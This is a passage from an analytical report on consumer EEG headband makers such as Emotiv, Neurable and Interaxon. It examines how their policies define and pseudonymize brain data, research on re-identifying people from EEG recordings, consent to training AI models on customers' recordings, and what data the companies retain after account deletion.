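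| Full record | Anna Berg, email address, 41, left-handed, Bergen, raw signal, 48 minutes | Her name |
| Pseudonymized | Code 7F3K, 41, left-handed, Bergen, raw signal, 48 minutes | A separate list that pairs 7F3K with her name |
| De-identified, with no code | 41, left-handed, Bergen, raw signal, 48 minutes | Her other details, or another recording of her brain |
| Aggregated | Average for 2,000 customers in their forties: 52 minutes | Very little, unless the group is small or its members are alike |
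| Anonymous | "Aged 40 to 49, 45 to 60 minutes", the same as thousands of other entries | Nothing that anyone is reasonably likely to use |

"De-identified" is the loosest of these terms, because it means only that the company has removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. It applies to Anna's record with or without a code. It is unclear from the coverage, including Tech Times UK, whether Interaxon left a code on the recordings it used for training. A code benefits Anna too, because as long as the company has both the code and the list, it can show her last month's sleep and find her recordings if she wants them deleted.

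Whether a recording is anonymous depends on what other people know as well as on what the company deleted. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which a nameless record can reveal information about a particular person. A colleague who knows that Anna owns the headband might recognize her from a record of a left-handed 41-year-old in Bergen. Someone with another dataset, such as a marketing list with ages and postcodes, could look for matching entries. Even an average can reveal something about an individual. If all 2,000 customers in the group had insomnia, anyone who knew that Anna was one of them would learn that she has it.

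### Emotiv's account name and OwnerID

In its policy of July 3, 2025, Emotiv defines personal information as any information a user provides that identifies or could identify them. It excludes EEG data because, it says, the data on their own "cannot identify you".

Emotiv's argument relies on storing names and recordings separately. A customer's account contains their email address, licence details and user name, which Emotiv calls the EmotivID. When the customer signs up, Emotiv also creates a number called the OwnerID and stores their EEG data under it. Only the account links this number to the EmotivID. Emotiv uses that link to find the customer's recordings when they log in, but someone who works only with the stored recordings sees the number instead of a name.

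This is a sensible safeguard, because a thief who copied only the recordings would not get customers' names with them. Emotiv also commits to using pseudonymized data, without accessing personal information, unless a service explicitly requires it. But the policy calls the OwnerID "anonymous" in a paragraph headed "Pseudonymization". "Pseudonymous" is more accurate, because Emotiv runs the account system and can connect a recording to a customer for as long as the account exists.

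Emotiv also excludes demographic data from personal information, including age, gender, country of residence and birth, handedness, education, number of languages spoken and musical ability. Each detail reveals little alone, but together they can greatly reduce the number of people a recording could belong to. Sixty ages, two genders, left- or right-handedness, five levels of education and four numbers of languages already make 4,800 combinations. In a country with a few hundred Emotiv users, many of them would probably have a unique combination. Pernet and colleagues cite an analysis of brain-imaging datasets that found a higher risk of identification from demographic details than from clinical scores, for the same reason.

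The definition affects what customers can ask for. Emotiv lets users request a copy of their personal information or have it corrected or removed, but these rights don't cover EEG data. If Anna used an Emotiv headset, she could ask the company to correct a misspelled surname but not a misleading attention score. She could still see her recordings by logging in, so this exclusion matters more for removal than for access. The policy doesn't require Emotiv to delete any recordings when she asks it to remove her personal information, and it lets the company keep pseudonymized recordings after she closes her account. The law may give her stronger rights than the policy does.

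Two other passages in the policy are hard to reconcile with the claim that EEG data cannot identify anyone. Emotiv says it collects personal information when people interact with its services, "such as by submitting EEG Data". It gives the same example for protected health information, a term from US health privacy law that the policy defines as individually identifiable health information.

The words "on its own" could reconcile these statements in two ways. Submitting a recording may also send an IP address, which Emotiv does count as personal information. Or Emotiv may mean that a recording becomes health information once the company combines it with an account. Both readings are plausible, but the second makes the exclusion much less useful as a description of practice, because Emotiv also holds the OwnerID and the link for an active customer's recording. Customers can't tell from the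 policy whether a recording has the protections that Emotiv promises for health information or is non-personal data that it can use for research and product improvement.

### Neurable's wider definition

By contrast, Neurable's services policy lists raw EEG, and the data derived from it to measure focus, as personal information. Its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* (2024) also counts both as consumer health data if they are "linked or reasonably linkable" to the user and identify the user's past, present or future health status. In its latest terms of service, in force since November 30, 2026, Neurable refers to EEG as consumer health data without repeating those conditions.

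As a result, Neurable users' rights of access and deletion cover brainwaves as well as names and email addresses. On a natural reading, these definitions would still cover Anna's recording if the company replaced her name with a code, because it could still link the code to her.

The difference between the companies shrinks once Neurable removes identifying information from the data, because its health data policy doesn't apply to de-identified data. Neurable promises not to try to re-identify anyone, but it may share the data with third parties, and the policy mentions no similar promise from them.

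Many other companies share data on these terms. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) reviewed the privacy policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, virtual and augmented reality headsets, and fitness wearables. Nine said they share de-identified or aggregated data with third parties, and none of the others that collect data about users' mental states clearly ruled it out. For customers of these companies, privacy depends largely on whether anyone could trace a nameless recording back to them.

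### How well EEG tells people apart

Tech Times UK illustrates the risk with a small experiment from *Individual identification based on resting-state EEG* (Choi, Choi and Hwang, 2018). The researchers recorded 17 people while they repeatedly opened and closed their eyes. The increase in alpha-wave strength at each point on the head varied from person to person. By comparing these patterns, the researchers identified the right person with a mean accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 5.9% for guessing.

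A companion paper shows that such results depend heavily on the equipment. In *Development of a Biometric Authentication System Based on Electroencephalography*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2018) also tested 17 people, using 31 electrodes with conductive gel. Accuracy was 92% with all 31 electrodes, 76% with eight around the back of the head, and much lower with three. Muse headbands have no electrodes at the back of the head. The team recorded each person on a single day, so they couldn't tell whether the patterns would still match a week later.

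Tech Times UK also quotes a warning from researchers at the University of South-Eastern Norway that conventional anonymization is often insufficient for signals like EEG. The warning comes from *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (Sadiq and Toorani, 2026), a study of a stronger method than deleting names. The researchers computed features from hospital recordings and added random noise to limit how much any one patient could affect the released data. They measured how much the noise reduced the data's usefulness but left tests of re-identification for future work, so the paper gives good reasons for caution but no estimate of how often someone could recognize a patient.

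Studies that record the same people more than once provide better evidence. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, used a public dataset of 54 people who imagined moving their hands in two separate sessions. They trained software on recordings from the first session, labeled by person, then tested whether it could match recordings from the second session to the right people. With 20 electrodes, the best method was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 1.85% for guessing. This is strong evidence that a recognizable pattern can persist from one session to the next, at least among a few dozen people recorded in the same experiment.

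*Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2025) reports the largest of these tests over time, with 6,007 sessions from 345 people who memorized words while wearing medical-grade headsets. The researchers trained a model on 230 of these people, used 15 to tune it, and tested it on the remaining 100. The model scores how similar two recordings are, and a pair counts as a match if its score is above a threshold the researchers choose. Lowering the threshold means the model misses fewer true matches but produces more false matches between different people. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, and guessing would give 50%.

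With one second of signal, the equal error rate was 10.3% overall. It was 6.7% when the recordings were a day apart and 14.3% when they were a year apart, so the pattern fades but remains useful. Four seconds of signal brought the overall rate down to 6.2%, but 32 seconds only lowered it to 4.6%. A whole night of sleep might therefore help much less than its length suggests, because some differences between sessions, such as how the sensors sit, affect the entire recording.

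Fallahi and colleagues repeated the test using only the electrode positions found on consumer devices, to estimate what a headband with few sensors could do. With four seconds of signal, the equal error rate was 8.7% for the 14 positions of the Emotiv Epoc X and 13.1% for the four positions of the Muse 2. The signals were still medical-grade, so the test shows the effect of having fewer sensors but not of having worse ones.

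In *NeuroShield* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2026), the same three researchers later tested recordings from a real Emotiv headset. They trained an identity model on recordings from 15,762 people and then adapted it to the Emotiv data. With four seconds of signal, the equal error rate was 9.6%, close to the simulated result, although the Emotiv dataset contained only 30 people and the final test used only some of them. For earbuds, *An Investigation of Ear-EEG Signals for a Novel Biometric Authentication System* (Avola, Crocetti and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 82% in identifying people, on the only suitable dataset the researchers could find.

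Taken literally, Emotiv's claim that a recording "cannot" identify anyone by itself is too strong. EEG contains patterns that can distinguish one person from another, and researchers have found them in recordings from one of Emotiv's headsets. The claim that a recording "does not" identify anyone by itself is easier to defend.

Pernet and colleagues reached a similar position by asking brain-imaging researchers to rate 34 types of data from 1 to 5. Raw EEG received 2 for the likelihood of re-identification (attaching a name to a recording) and 3 for singling out (telling it apart from other people's recordings). The panel classed it as "distinctive", between "identifiable" and "low likelihood".

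The raw signal received 3 for singling out, while the power spectrum, which shows how strong each rhythm is, received 4. The 3 is probably too low, because anyone with ordinary EEG software can compute the power spectrum from the raw signal, so the raw signal must contain at least as much information about a person. The ratings are also expert opinions rather than measured rates, and they come from a project that aimed to make research data easier to share. Still, the distinction between singling out and naming is sound, and reports about "brain fingerprints" often blur it.

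### Why an attacker needs a reference recording

To identify a nameless EEG recording as Anna's, an outsider needs another recording that they know is hers, just as a fingerprint on a glass leads to a name only if someone has the owner's fingerprints on file. In every experiment above, the software compared new recordings with earlier ones from people whom the researchers had already identified, at least by participant number.

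Most outsiders would struggle to put a name to an EEG recording because, as Pernet and colleagues point out, there are no widely available databases linking brain recordings to names. A raw MRI scan of the head can be riskier, since software can reconstruct the face and search for it among the named photographs that many people post online.

Some people and organizations do have reference recordings. A hospital may have Anna's EEG from an epilepsy examination, an employer may have tested her with a headset at work, and a company that buys two headband makers may find her in both archives. Someone she lives with could get a recording by asking her to try on their device.

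A reference recording from different equipment may be much less useful. When Fallahi and colleagues compared recordings from two medical headsets, the equal error rate was between 39% and 44%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. For another pair of headsets, it was about 12.5%, probably because the training data included 122 people recorded on both headsets of that pair, but only a handful recorded on both of the first. Matching a hospital recording to a headband recording might therefore require training data from many people who had used both devices.

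The company that made the headband is in the best position to link a nameless recording to a person. If it still has a list of codes and names, it can look the person up without comparing brainwaves. Even if it has removed all codes from an old archive, it could in principle match those recordings to new ones that continuing customers send through their accounts from the same kind of device. Deleting names from a training set doesn't prevent this matching, though none of the coverage suggests that Interaxon has tried it.

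Singling someone out can matter even when nobody learns their name. If two nameless recordings clearly come from the same person, a researcher or data buyer can combine the information in each. One dataset may include the person's age and another their medication, which together make it easier to work out who they are.

### From a household to 100,000 users

How easily a nameless recording can be matched to a person depends heavily on the number of possible people. Suppose someone compares a known recording of Anna's brain with nameless recordings, one of which is hers, and sets the threshold so that 1% of comparisons with other people produce a false match. At this setting, the method Fallahi and colleagues tested with a full set of electrodes and four seconds of signal missed about 28% of true matches, so it would find Anna about 72% of the time.

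| Other people in the comparison | Expected false matches | Share of expected matches that are Anna's |
|---|---|---|
| 3, in a household of four | 0.03 | 96% |
| 50, in an office | 0.5 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |

Among 100,000 other users, Anna's recording would be hard to pick out from about 1,000 false matches. In her household, a match would almost certainly be hers. A family member could therefore use the method to find out which of four people wore a shared headband on a particular night, even though it is useless for searching a company's whole archive. Using four sensors instead of a full cap would make the results worse in every row, but the household would remain by far the easiest case.

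Other details can narrow the search. If Anna's age, handedness and city reduce the 100,000 candidates to 100, the expected number of false matches falls from 1,000 to one. The signal and those details together might be enough to find her, even if neither is enough alone. This is why it matters that Emotiv treats demographic data as non-personal.

An attacker could also ignore the threshold and pick the closest match, but a larger pool makes this harder too. Pernet and colleagues cite research that matched photographs with MRI scans from which the face had been removed. Accuracy was 9.6% with 157 candidates, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. Even the last figure is hundreds of times better than chance, though it would be little help to someone looking for one particular person.

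Better models may change these numbers. In 2025, Fallahi and colleagues estimated that training on between 2,000 and 16,000 people might bring EEG close to the standards for commercial biometric systems, some of which allow only one false match in 10,000 comparisons. Their 2026 model used data from nearly 16,000 people, but on the memory recordings it lowered the four-second error rate only from 6.2% to 5.5%. Even with one false match in 10,000 comparisons, a search among 100,000 people would produce about ten false matches, and the 2025 method would miss Anna about 65% of the time.

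But that may underestimate what headband companies could achieve. *NeuroShield* found that recording the same people on several occasions helped training more than adding people recorded once. A company with years of nightly recordings from its customers has this kind of data. It could train an identity model on the same archive it uses for sleep staging, though nothing in the coverage indicates that any headband company has done so.

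Companies could also do more than remove names. Muhaimin and Nagarajan altered each person's recordings so that the relationships between electrodes looked more like the group average. The accuracy of the best identification method then fell from 90.8% to 9.9%, which is still about five times chance. Software that recognized imagined movements lost only 2.1 percentage points. A sleep company would need to adapt their version, because it keeps only rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles a second and so removes delta waves.

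### What a nameless recording can reveal

Identifying Anna and learning about her health are different problems. Software might recognize that two recordings are hers without detecting anything about her health, or find signs of epilepsy in a recording without revealing whose it is. Finding those signs could help a researcher without harming Anna, as long as no one connects the recording to her.

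Researchers have tried to predict many traits from body and brain signals. Magee and colleagues cite work on sexual orientation, personality, drug use and mental health conditions, using EEG, eye tracking and heart rate. Some of these results come from sensors other than EEG, and some EEG methods require the experimenter to control what a person sees. For example, EEG can show whether someone finds an image familiar, but only if they look at the image during the recording. There are far fewer opportunities to do this when someone wears a headband in a dark bedroom. REVE's high accuracy in detecting depression came from recordings made for research.

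Emotiv's definition covers only whether a recording can identify someone. Even if its recordings could not identify anyone, a model might still infer health information from them, and the company could link the result to a customer through their account. Magee and colleagues argue that brain data needs extra protection even after de-identification, partly because of such inferences. The argument is stronger for raw recordings, which companies can reanalyze later, than for a single sleep score.

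It's also possible to overstate the danger. A wrong inference can also harm someone, but a company that wants to know whether a customer is stressed or sleeps badly can often learn it from the survey answers and app activity it already has. Pernet and colleagues similarly consider the identification risk from sharing brain-imaging data, apart from faces, no higher in theory than the risk from the clicks and typing rhythms that digital companies use every day to single people out for advertising.

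### What nobody has shown for Muse recordings

None of these identification studies used recordings from Muse customers. The closest, the simulation with four electrode positions, used signals from medical-grade headsets. Choi, Muhaimin, Fallahi and their colleagues tested people who were awake and following instructions. Sleep at home provides hours of signal, but the headband can shift during the night and no experimenter controls what the wearer does. Identification could therefore be easier or harder than in the laboratory.

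The coverage also includes no case in which someone linked a name to a recording Interaxon used for training, or discovered a customer's illness from one. Tech Times UK rightly cautions that findings from clinical EEG systems don't establish the same risks for Muse, which has fewer electrodes. But the lack of reported cases isn't evidence that the recordings are anonymous, especially since outsiders can't examine them.

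Interaxon could test this without releasing any recordings. With the consent of perhaps 1,000 customers, it could take two nights of recordings from each, several months apart, remove the names and ask independent researchers to match each person's two nights. The researchers could report how often they found the right person among ten, 100 and 1,000 candidates, with and without details such as age. A separate test could measure how accurately a model detects particular health conditions.

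## How users are asked to consent

Emotiv and Neurable both ask for agreement when a customer creates an account, usually after the customer has bought the device and wants to try it. Tapping "I agree" may be enough to form a contract, but it is much weaker evidence that the customer wanted their brain data to train an AI model. Removing the customer's name from a recording also doesn't mean the customer agreed to how the company uses it.

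### The four parts of valid consent

Consent is informed if people know what they are agreeing to. According to Hanley and colleagues, research participants should ideally learn what researchers can use their data for, how long researchers can keep it, and whether, with whom and on what terms they can share it. Consent is specific if people can accept one purpose and refuse another. It is freely given if people who refuse can still use everything that could work without the data. It is revocable if people can change their minds later.

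In its November 2026 terms of service, Neurable reserves the right to use de-identified brain data to improve its service, "including its models and features". In another clause, it says the software behind its reports may include machine-learning or AI models. These terms are fairly informative by the industry's standards. From the two clauses, a careful reader can work out that recordings may help improve AI, but not what kind of model or what else the model is for.

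Consent under Emotiv's 2025 policy isn't specific, because accepting the licence agreement covers the service, research and product improvement together. Someone who wants an attention score but doesn't want to take part in research can't refuse the research when accepting the agreement.

Whether consent is freely given depends on whether the feature needs the data. In its 2024 health data policy, Neurable warns that it may be unable to provide some services to people who withhold required data. This condition is reasonable for a focus score, which requires brainwave data. It would be harder to justify for AI training, since an app can score a person's focus without adding the recording to a training set.

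Users can use the app to leave Neurosity's third-party research programme, but the company's promise to those who leave covers only new studies.

Even a well-worded clause doesn't inform customers who skip it. In an article on its website, Neurosity describes the usual system: "You read a privacy policy (you don't, but legally you could)". A short question in the app when the choice matters would probably reach more customers than a better paragraph in a long document.

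### Emotiv's arrangement in July 2025

Under Emotiv's July 2025 policy, users needed an account to use the company's services and see their own recordings. Their acceptance of the licence agreement covered EEG data from any Emotiv-enabled application. If they played one of Emotiv's online games, it also covered what Emotiv calls "experiment data", which could include reaction times, eye movements and survey answers.

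Emotiv's policy required a new request for consent in two situations. If another company wanted EEG data from a user of its application, the application had to ask for the user's explicit consent. The company then received a de-identified copy of only the data recorded while the user was using its application. Users who joined an online experiment had to be told its purpose and how their data would be used, and had to agree explicitly each time they took part. The rules for experiments show that Emotiv knew how to ask for informed and specific consent.

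Anna could at most opt out of Emotiv's everyday use of her recordings, which continued until she objected. The policy doesn't list which applications offered an opt-out or what service restrictions followed from using it. Some restrictions may have been unavoidable, since Emotiv couldn't show Anna her old sessions on a new computer if it had never stored them. If it also withheld features that didn't need her data, it was penalizing her for opting out. Without a list, customers couldn't tell which kind of restriction they faced until they had opted out.

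Emotiv names "Control" as one of three principles behind its approach to privacy. This would have been much more convincing if Anna could have refused to let Emotiv use her EEG data for research and product development while keeping everything else.

Emotiv's policy also made it easy for users to accept changes without noticing. The company promised to notify them of material changes by email or in some other way, which could include posting the new policy on its website. But any use of the services after the effective date, except to read the policy itself, counted as agreement to the processing of both personal and non-personal information. A user could therefore accept a new use of their brain data by putting on the headset.

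There is a reasonable case for treating continued use as agreement to small changes. Companies often correct addresses or clarify wording, and customers asked to approve every edit would soon learn to approve them without reading. Using brain recordings for a new purpose is a much bigger change. Someone who keeps using a headset afterward may approve of the new purpose, may have missed the email, or may just want to keep using a device they have paid for.

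It is also unclear whether Emotiv regarded acceptance of the licence as full consent. Emotiv writes in *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation* that it has invested in fully disclosing the data it collects and its legal basis for collecting them. The 2025 policy lists several legal bases, including consent, contractual necessity and legitimate interests, but only for personal information. Emotiv excludes EEG data from that category, so customers cannot tell from the list which basis applies to those data.

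### Why outsiders need a separate yes

Emotiv required users to consent again before an outside researcher could receive a recording from one experiment, but not before Emotiv used years of their recordings for its own research. It does not explain the difference, although there are some good reasons for it.

A company loses control of a recording once someone else has a copy. Emotiv warns volunteers that it can't delete experiment data already in a third party's possession. Customers have also chosen to deal with Emotiv but may never have heard of the outside researcher. They expect a company to process their recordings to provide the service, so asking them before every such use would be pointless.

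These reasons are much weaker for AI training. Under Emotiv's arrangement, the outsider received de-identified data from one experiment or one application, while Emotiv had the data from all of them and the account that linked it to a name. The company's own use deserved at least as much care, judging by how much the recipient could learn about Anna.

A company can also train a brain foundation model on customers' recordings and license the model to a drug maker while keeping every recording on its own servers. A rule about sharing recordings would not apply to this deal, so customers who have refused all sharing may mistakenly think that other companies can't benefit commercially from their data.

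Emotiv required explicit consent for online experiments, including those it designed itself. It asked for consent when research looked like a study, with a beginning, a task and sometimes a payment, but not when research took place in the background. The reason may be partly commercial, since many customers would never turn on a setting that was off by default, which would leave Emotiv with fewer recordings.

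### Emotiv's change to opt-in

許 reports that Emotiv, under pressure from the *Science* investigation, has since revised its privacy terms so that it may train AI models on de-identified neural data only if users have explicitly opted in. The evidence for this change comes from press coverage, and 許 gives neither the new policy's date nor its wording.

Emotiv's *Cookie Policy* (2026), in force since August 6, refers readers to the privacy policy and a separate "Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy" for the rules on EEG. The July 2025 policy doesn't mention the health data policy. This is evidence that Emotiv had reorganized its documents by August, but it doesn't show when the opt-in began.

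If the report is accurate, Emotiv's change gives users a choice, whereas Bradbury's summary of Interaxon's new policy mentions only disclosure. How much control users gain depends on details the report doesn't give. The opt-in might apply only to new recordings, leaving earlier ones available for training. Emotiv might still restrict services for people who decline. It might also have kept its older permission to use EEG data for research and improvement, in which case much would depend on what the company counts as training a model.

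Emotiv's cookie policy shows how the company could offer a better choice. Visitors in Europe can accept or reject cookies by category, and all non-essential cookies are off until they agree. Rejecting takes the same number of clicks as accepting, and people can withdraw consent later without losing access to Emotiv's products. These visitors have more detailed control over cookies, including whether the website remembers their preferred language, than Emotiv gave them over their brain recordings in 2025.

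European rules explain much of the cookie design. American visitors get weaker protection, since some optional cookies run until the visitor objects. For brain data, Colorado requires companies to get consent first, while California gives people a limited right to opt out, according to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025).

### How other companies ask

Neurosity, NextSense and Neurable all give users more choice about the sharing of their data than about the company's own use of it. None of the documents in the table describes a separate choice about training the company's own models.

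| Document | What needs a separate yes | The company's own model training | How changes take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotiv, policy of July 2025 | Experiments and third-party applications | Not mentioned; research and improvement come with the licence | Continued use counts as agreement |
| Neurosity, policy of 2019 | Third-party research programme | Not mentioned; research and "product enhancement" apply to all app users | Company posts the new version and may send an email |
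| NextSense, policy of September 2025 | Sharing identifiable data, with exceptions such as service providers | Optimizing algorithms is a listed use | Company asks again if a change affects consent |
| Neurable, terms of November 2026 | Collecting or sharing health and neural data | De-identified data may improve its models | Users must accept material changes in the app |

Neurosity's policy includes "improving products" in its description of the voluntary research programme, so volunteers may be helping another company develop something to sell, which the programme's name doesn't make clear. A different clause allows Neurosity to provide de-identified data to researchers "in connection with research programs". People who decline to volunteer are protected if this means only the voluntary programme, but their data could still reach outside researchers if it includes other programmes.

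Hanley and colleagues report that Neurosity released an open-source brain foundation model trained on hospital recordings from Temple University, probably supplemented with data from its own device. If its customers' recordings were included, Neurosity's voluntary programme gave them no say, because it covers only third-party research.

NextSense promises that data sharing is "off by default". In the introduction, Shure also promises explicit consent, but the full policy lists optimizing sleep and focus algorithms as a use of customers' data and describes no separate question about it. Under the policy, people agree to its terms by using the services. If NextSense counts this as explicit consent, customers would consent to that use just by wearing the earbuds. NextSense may well ask a separate question during setup, which would make its promise much stronger.

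NextSense handles changes to its privacy policy better than Emotiv did in 2025. It promises to announce material changes before they take effect and to ask customers to reconfirm their consent if a change affects it. These protections depend on the company's judgment of which changes qualify.

Neurable's new terms are the most careful of the four documents. Neurable asks separately in the app for consent to collect or share health or neural data, and accepting the terms does not count as that consent. Changes to the terms cannot expand how it uses these data without separate consent. The terms also tighten the 2024 rules on sharing. Neurable now promises to get separate consent before disclosing de-identified brain data to anyone except its service providers, and to forbid recipients by contract from re-identifying people.

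Neurable's terms include permission to use de-identified data for improving models in a section on intellectual property, as part of a licence that users grant by accepting the terms. The licence is subject to Neurable's privacy policies and any consent the user has given, so what it allows depends heavily on the wording of the consent screen. Neurable's 2024 policy requires users to opt in to raw EEG collection. Someone who opts in only to get better focus scores may also be supplying training data, unless the app lets users agree to one without the other.

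On its website, Neurable criticizes companies that rely on opt-outs and promises not to "strip functionality without consent", but its terms are less generous. Some features cannot work without the health data consent, which is fair if they need brain data. But if a user doesn't accept a material change to the terms, Neurable may limit features that depend on the change or end the service altogether. The old terms apply in the meantime, so doing nothing doesn't count as agreeing.

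### What people say they want

Research on attitudes suggests that being asked for consent matters to people. For *Privacy in the Age of Neurotechnology* (2023), Kablo and Arias-Cabarcos surveyed people in Europe through the recruitment platform Prolific in March 2023. They didn't mention privacy in the survey's title or introduction, to avoid steering the answers. From 435 responses, they removed duplicates, people outside the target area and people who failed attention checks. They then excluded another 60 who said that sending brain signals to one or more of the recipients made no sense, which left 287.

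Each participant rated 116 situations in which a device sent the user's brain signals to someone, on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). Ten situations named only a recipient, such as a doctor, an employer or the device's manufacturer. The other 106 added one of 15 conditions, for example that the data would stay confidential or that the recipient would use them for marketing. Because the same people rated situations with and without each condition, the researchers could estimate how much the condition mattered to them.

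Adding "verifiable and revocable consent" made a significant difference in 90% of the comparisons and led to more favourable ratings overall. Participants found sharing data for marketing less acceptable, whoever received it. They were most willing to share with doctors and academic researchers and were ambivalent about manufacturers. They found sharing with employers unacceptable under every condition, including when the purpose was safety.

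Assumptions about consent were also linked to the ratings, as the researchers had noticed in a pilot test. About half the participants (51%) assumed that the user had agreed in every situation, even when the description didn't mention it. Their average rating was 0.13, compared with −0.25 among those who judged each situation as described. The difference is statistically significant but small on a scale from −2 to 2. It doesn't prove that assuming consent raised the ratings, because people who assume that companies ask permission may be more trusting in general. The comparison of the same person's ratings with and without consent is better evidence.

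If half of a fairly technical group assumed there was consent, many customers may also believe that a company would have asked them before using their recordings for something new.

These participants were not typical headset owners. Only seven owned or had used a device of this kind. Four in five were under 35, 62% were men, and 42.5% had a background in information technology. Participants under 45 were slightly more willing to share than those aged 45 to 64, so an older group might be more reluctant. None of the 15 conditions mentioned AI training. The closest condition was using the data to improve the device's performance, which participants could easily have taken to mean fixing a sensor.

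In a newer survey of 500 US consumers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, 39% expressed interest in noninvasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices for Sleep* (2026). Someone can want a sleep headband and still object to AI training on the recordings, so the result doesn't show how many customers would opt in.

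### Whether broad consent is enough

Medical researchers often rely on broad consent, in which people allow future studies that have not been planned yet. Researchers collecting EEG today cannot list every question that scientists will want to answer in ten years. Contacting thousands of participants again for each new study would be slow and expensive, and those who replied might differ from those who didn't. The benefits can be large, as with seizure detection in intensive care, and using existing recordings requires no further tests on patients. Many people would accept a general request for these purposes, and the European participants' openness to doctors and researchers is consistent with this.

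Hanley and colleagues argue that developers' need for labelled recordings used to be a hidden safeguard in broad consent. A collection with seizure labels mostly led to software for detecting seizures, so participants could guess the general direction of future studies, if not the exact ones. But developers of foundation models don't have to choose the final use before training begins.

In one example, a participant allows future research on a de-identified recording, and a university team uses it to train a model for clinical diagnosis. The team publishes the model so that others can build medical tools. A surveillance company downloads it and adapts it to track employees' stress and attention at work. Neither the participant nor the university team could reasonably have anticipated this use, although it is technically straightforward.

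Participants who agree to the storage of raw EEG today also can't know what a model will be able to infer about them from it in 2036. Hanley and colleagues leave open whether consent to such open-ended use can ever be meaningfully informed.

A defender of broad consent could answer that no consent covers every consequence, since patients agree to operations without knowing exactly how they will turn out. People can also knowingly accept uncertainty about future uses, provided that the request is honest about it. Hanley and colleagues propose wording for such a request. Instead of a vague reference to "future research", the consent form would explain that developers may use the recording to pretrain a general-purpose model, that others may later adapt the model for fields nobody can yet name, and that these uses may be commercial and unrelated to medicine.

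That would be an improvement, but agreeing to unknown uses mostly means trusting whoever will choose them. In academic research, an ethics board usually reviews studies on people, whereas consumer brain data is governed by terms of service, which Hanley and colleagues say offer only minimal protections. A company can partly make up for this by ruling out particular uses in advance. For example, Anna might accept training for any health purpose if the company promised never to license the model for monitoring employees.

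Developers also combine recordings that people supplied on different terms. Hanley and colleagues say Emotiv trained a foundation model on the Temple University hospital collection and its proprietary data. They recommend that developers follow the strictest terms attached to any of the combined data until better rules exist. Under that approach, if some people had allowed only medical research, the developer would have to limit the whole model to medical research or leave those people's recordings out.

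Headset companies can ask current customers for new consent through the app they use for every session. The strongest practical argument for broad consent, that asking again is difficult, therefore hardly applies to these companies. It applies better to a hospital that may have lost touch with patients it recorded 20 years ago. Neurable already plans to ask users in its app to accept material changes to its terms, and it could ask about a new use of their brain data the same way.

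## What happens when a user leaves or the company is sold

Customers who no longer want a company to use their brain data can withdraw consent, delete their account, ask the company to delete the recordings, or ask it to remove their influence from any model trained on them. These actions have different effects, though a customer may assume that one covers all four. Withdrawing consent restricts what the company may do from then on. Deleting an account closes the login and usually removes the name and email address. Neither necessarily erases the recordings, and erasing them doesn't change a model already trained on them.

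### Leaving Emotiv in July 2025

Suppose Anna has recorded 200 hours of brain data with an Emotiv headset and wants to leave. The table shows what each request would have achieved under Emotiv's policy of July 3, 2025, which the company has reportedly revised since.

| Anna's request | What Emotiv promises | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw consent | To stop uses of her personal information that depend on consent | Her account, and her recordings for research and product improvement |
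| Delete the account | To remove her personal information and destroy its link to her recordings | The recordings, under a number |
| Delete the recordings | Nothing specific | Possibly all of them |
| Remove their influence from a model | Nothing | The model, unchanged |

Anna can withdraw consent by email, but only for personal information, such as her email address. Emotiv's definition of personal information excludes EEG data, so the company may keep using her pseudonymized recordings and sharing them with its service providers. If she keeps wearing the headset, Emotiv may treat new recordings the same way, because the policy doesn't limit this permission to recordings made before she withdrew consent.

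If Anna deletes her account, Emotiv promises to destroy the only link between her identity and her OwnerID, the number under which it stores her EEG data. It keeps the recordings indefinitely, but Anna can no longer open them, and Emotiv says it can't restore her access.

Destroying the link between Anna and her recordings protects her privacy, but if she asks Emotiv a year later to erase them, it can truthfully reply that it no longer knows which ones are hers. Emotiv has also reportedly promised to train AI only on data from users who opt in. It can't ask the owner of an unlinked recording for permission, so the cautious course would be to leave such recordings out of training.

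It's also unclear how quickly the link disappears. In its section on closing an account, Emotiv says some information may remain in backup copies. If those include the account database, the company could in principle restore the link for a while after an account closes.

Anna would do better to download any recordings she wants to keep, ask Emotiv to erase its copies, and delete her account only after Emotiv confirms that it has. Emotiv could refuse, since its policy gives her no right to have EEG data erased. Emotiv also says in the policy that it generally keeps protected health information for at least six years. If it counts her recordings as such information, it might cite this rule to justify keeping them.

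### What other companies keep

Elemind sells a headband that plays sounds to help people sleep. When a customer deletes their account, the company removes their login details, date of birth and stated sleep preferences, according to Elemind's *Account Deletion*. It keeps the raw EEG, movement data, sleep scores, gender, weight and height, along with the date, time and time zone of each recording. Elemind calls the remaining data "anonymized" and says nobody can link them to the customer.

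That claim is doubtful. Few customers share the same gender, height and weight, and a long series of bedtimes and time zones can show when someone worked nights or travelled abroad. Someone who knew Anna's travel dates might recognize her record without analyzing her brainwaves. Elemind could reduce this risk by deleting the exact dates or replacing them with the number of days since the first recording.

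Neurable's November 2026 terms let users delete their account and associated data in the app, and the company promises to complete the deletion within 30 days. But its licence to use de-identified data to improve its models continues after deletion. The terms don't specify when Neurable de-identifies a recording. If it does so soon after each session, a permanent copy may already exist when a user asks for deletion. Under Neurable's 2024 health data policy, withdrawing consent affects only future collection and sharing.

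Neurable now discloses model training much more clearly than it did in its 2024 policy, which had passages on improving services. Its website policy of October 28, 2026 refers to removing identifiers from users' data and pooling the data "to train and improve our models". Neurable also commits in that policy not to reconnect pooled data with any person or account. This protects privacy but makes it hard to withdraw one person's recordings from the pool later.

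If a user stops using a Neurosity headset without deleting their account, the company's 2019 policy allows it to keep their personal information for up to ten years of inactivity. If the user deletes the account, personal information may stay in the database for up to 30 days, and Neurosity may continue to use de-identified data indefinitely.

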